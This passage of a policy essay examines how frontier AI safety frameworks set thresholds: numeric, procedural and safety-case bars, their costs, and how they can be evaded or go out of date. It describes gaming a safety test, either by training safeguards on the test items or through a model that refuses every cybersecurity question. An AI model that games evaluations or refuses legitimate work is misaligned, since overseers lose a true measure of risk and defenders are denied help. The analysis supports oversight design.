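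If the developer writes its own conditions, it can choose ones that will almost never occur. It also has to decide what "acceptably safe" means, so a safety case can bring back the vagueness it was supposed to remove. Someone independent should approve the conditions before release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation, which would let a regulator approve the conditions.

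OpenAI has moved some way towards this approach. In September 2026 it called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. But it doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

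### Testability, cost and risk

| | Measured bar | Procedural bar | Argued bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testability | High, if the test is fully defined | High for whether the reviewer agreed, low for whether the reviewer was right | High for the refuting results, lower for the quality of the argument |
| Cost | Low if software makes the attempts, higher with experts | The reviewer's time, secure access and possible delay | Highest, because someone has to write the case and keep checking it |
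| Link to actual risk | Only as close as the test is to real attacks | Depends on the reviewer's skill and independence | Potentially the closest, because the case can cover the whole system |
| Easiest way to evade it | Train the safeguards on the test | Choose a lenient reviewer | Choose conditions that never occur |

At two hours per attempt, 299 attempts would take one tester about 15 weeks of full-time work, a small cost for a company that trains frontier models. Collecting evidence for an argued bar could cost far more. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

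The measures that are easiest to test tend to be the least directly related to the risk. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes this trade-off for the thresholds that trigger safeguards. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A direct estimate of risk is the most relevant measure, but it is hard to make reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two.

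### Numbers that stop measuring the risk

Chalmers' *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list* includes the principle "Bad numbers beat good words", because people can at least improve a poor measurement. This is sound advice for a team that can quickly revise its specification. A bad number can do more harm in a safety framework, because it lets a developer prove that it kept its promise while the risk remains high. For example, xAI's old limit allowed a model to lie in almost half the cases on an honesty test.

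Exact numbers can also hide simple mistakes, such as a target set in the wrong direction. One of Gilb's examples measures the percentage of goods that customers return for repair or replacement. He sets a Fail level of 40% "or worse, less" and a Goal of 50% or more. Read literally, the Goal is met if customers send back at least half of the company's products.

A sensible measure can lose its value once it becomes a target, a problem often called Goodhart's law. A developer could train its model to refuse the kinds of prompts in the test while leaving it open to other attacks. Drawing the test tasks from a secret pool makes this harder. The model could also refuse every question about cybersecurity, which would give a failure rate of 0% but make the model useless to defenders. A second test made up of legitimate requests would catch this.

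Thresholds can also become outdated as models improve, which happened with OpenAI's virology test and Anthropic's quick biology tests. Once models routinely exceed a threshold, it no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from even more dangerous ones.

Baselines also go out of date. OpenAI compares the help a model gives in biology with that of the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a fixed year stops the standard from drifting as other tools improve, but may be too inflexible in the long run. A limit on computing power goes out of date faster if training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a model could reach that ability with an eighth of the original amount.

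The 1% bar has the same weakness, even if nobody cheats. Suppose people make 10,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, 1% succeed, and one success in 1,000 leads to severe harm. The expected number of cases of severe harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. If one success in 100 led to severe harm with a more capable model, the same bar would allow one case a year.

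Stelling and colleagues want developers to pair each level of danger with a required level of safeguards and to justify the pairing with a model of the risk. They also recommend safety margins. Ziosi and colleagues similarly want developers to explain their thresholds and relate them to the severity and likelihood of harm. A drafter could make each numerical threshold expire after a set period, such as 12 months, unless the developer justifies it again.

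### Number, procedure or open standard

A drafter should use a number if there is a good reason for the chosen limit and people can measure something closely related to the harm, even while others try to defeat the safeguards. Numbers also suit deadlines and intervals, which are easy to measure and hard to dispute.

If nobody can justify a limit but it is clear what a careful developer would do, the drafter should specify a procedure, including who must act and by when. If the decision depends on weighing different kinds of evidence, it is better to keep the open standard and have someone independent apply it.

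| Current wording | Better form | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Google: "periodic" risk assessments | Number | At least every six months |
| OpenAI: stop misuse "within an acceptable time frame" | Number | Within a stated time, based on past alerts and drills |
| Google: approval by the "appropriate governance function" | Procedure | Name the body, and publish the date of its decision |
| OpenAI: risks "sufficiently minimized" | Open standard and independent decider | A named outside body judges a published safety case |

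The last rewrite can still include a number as a minimum. For example, the outside body could be allowed to reject a product that passed the 299-attempt test, but not to approve one that failed it.
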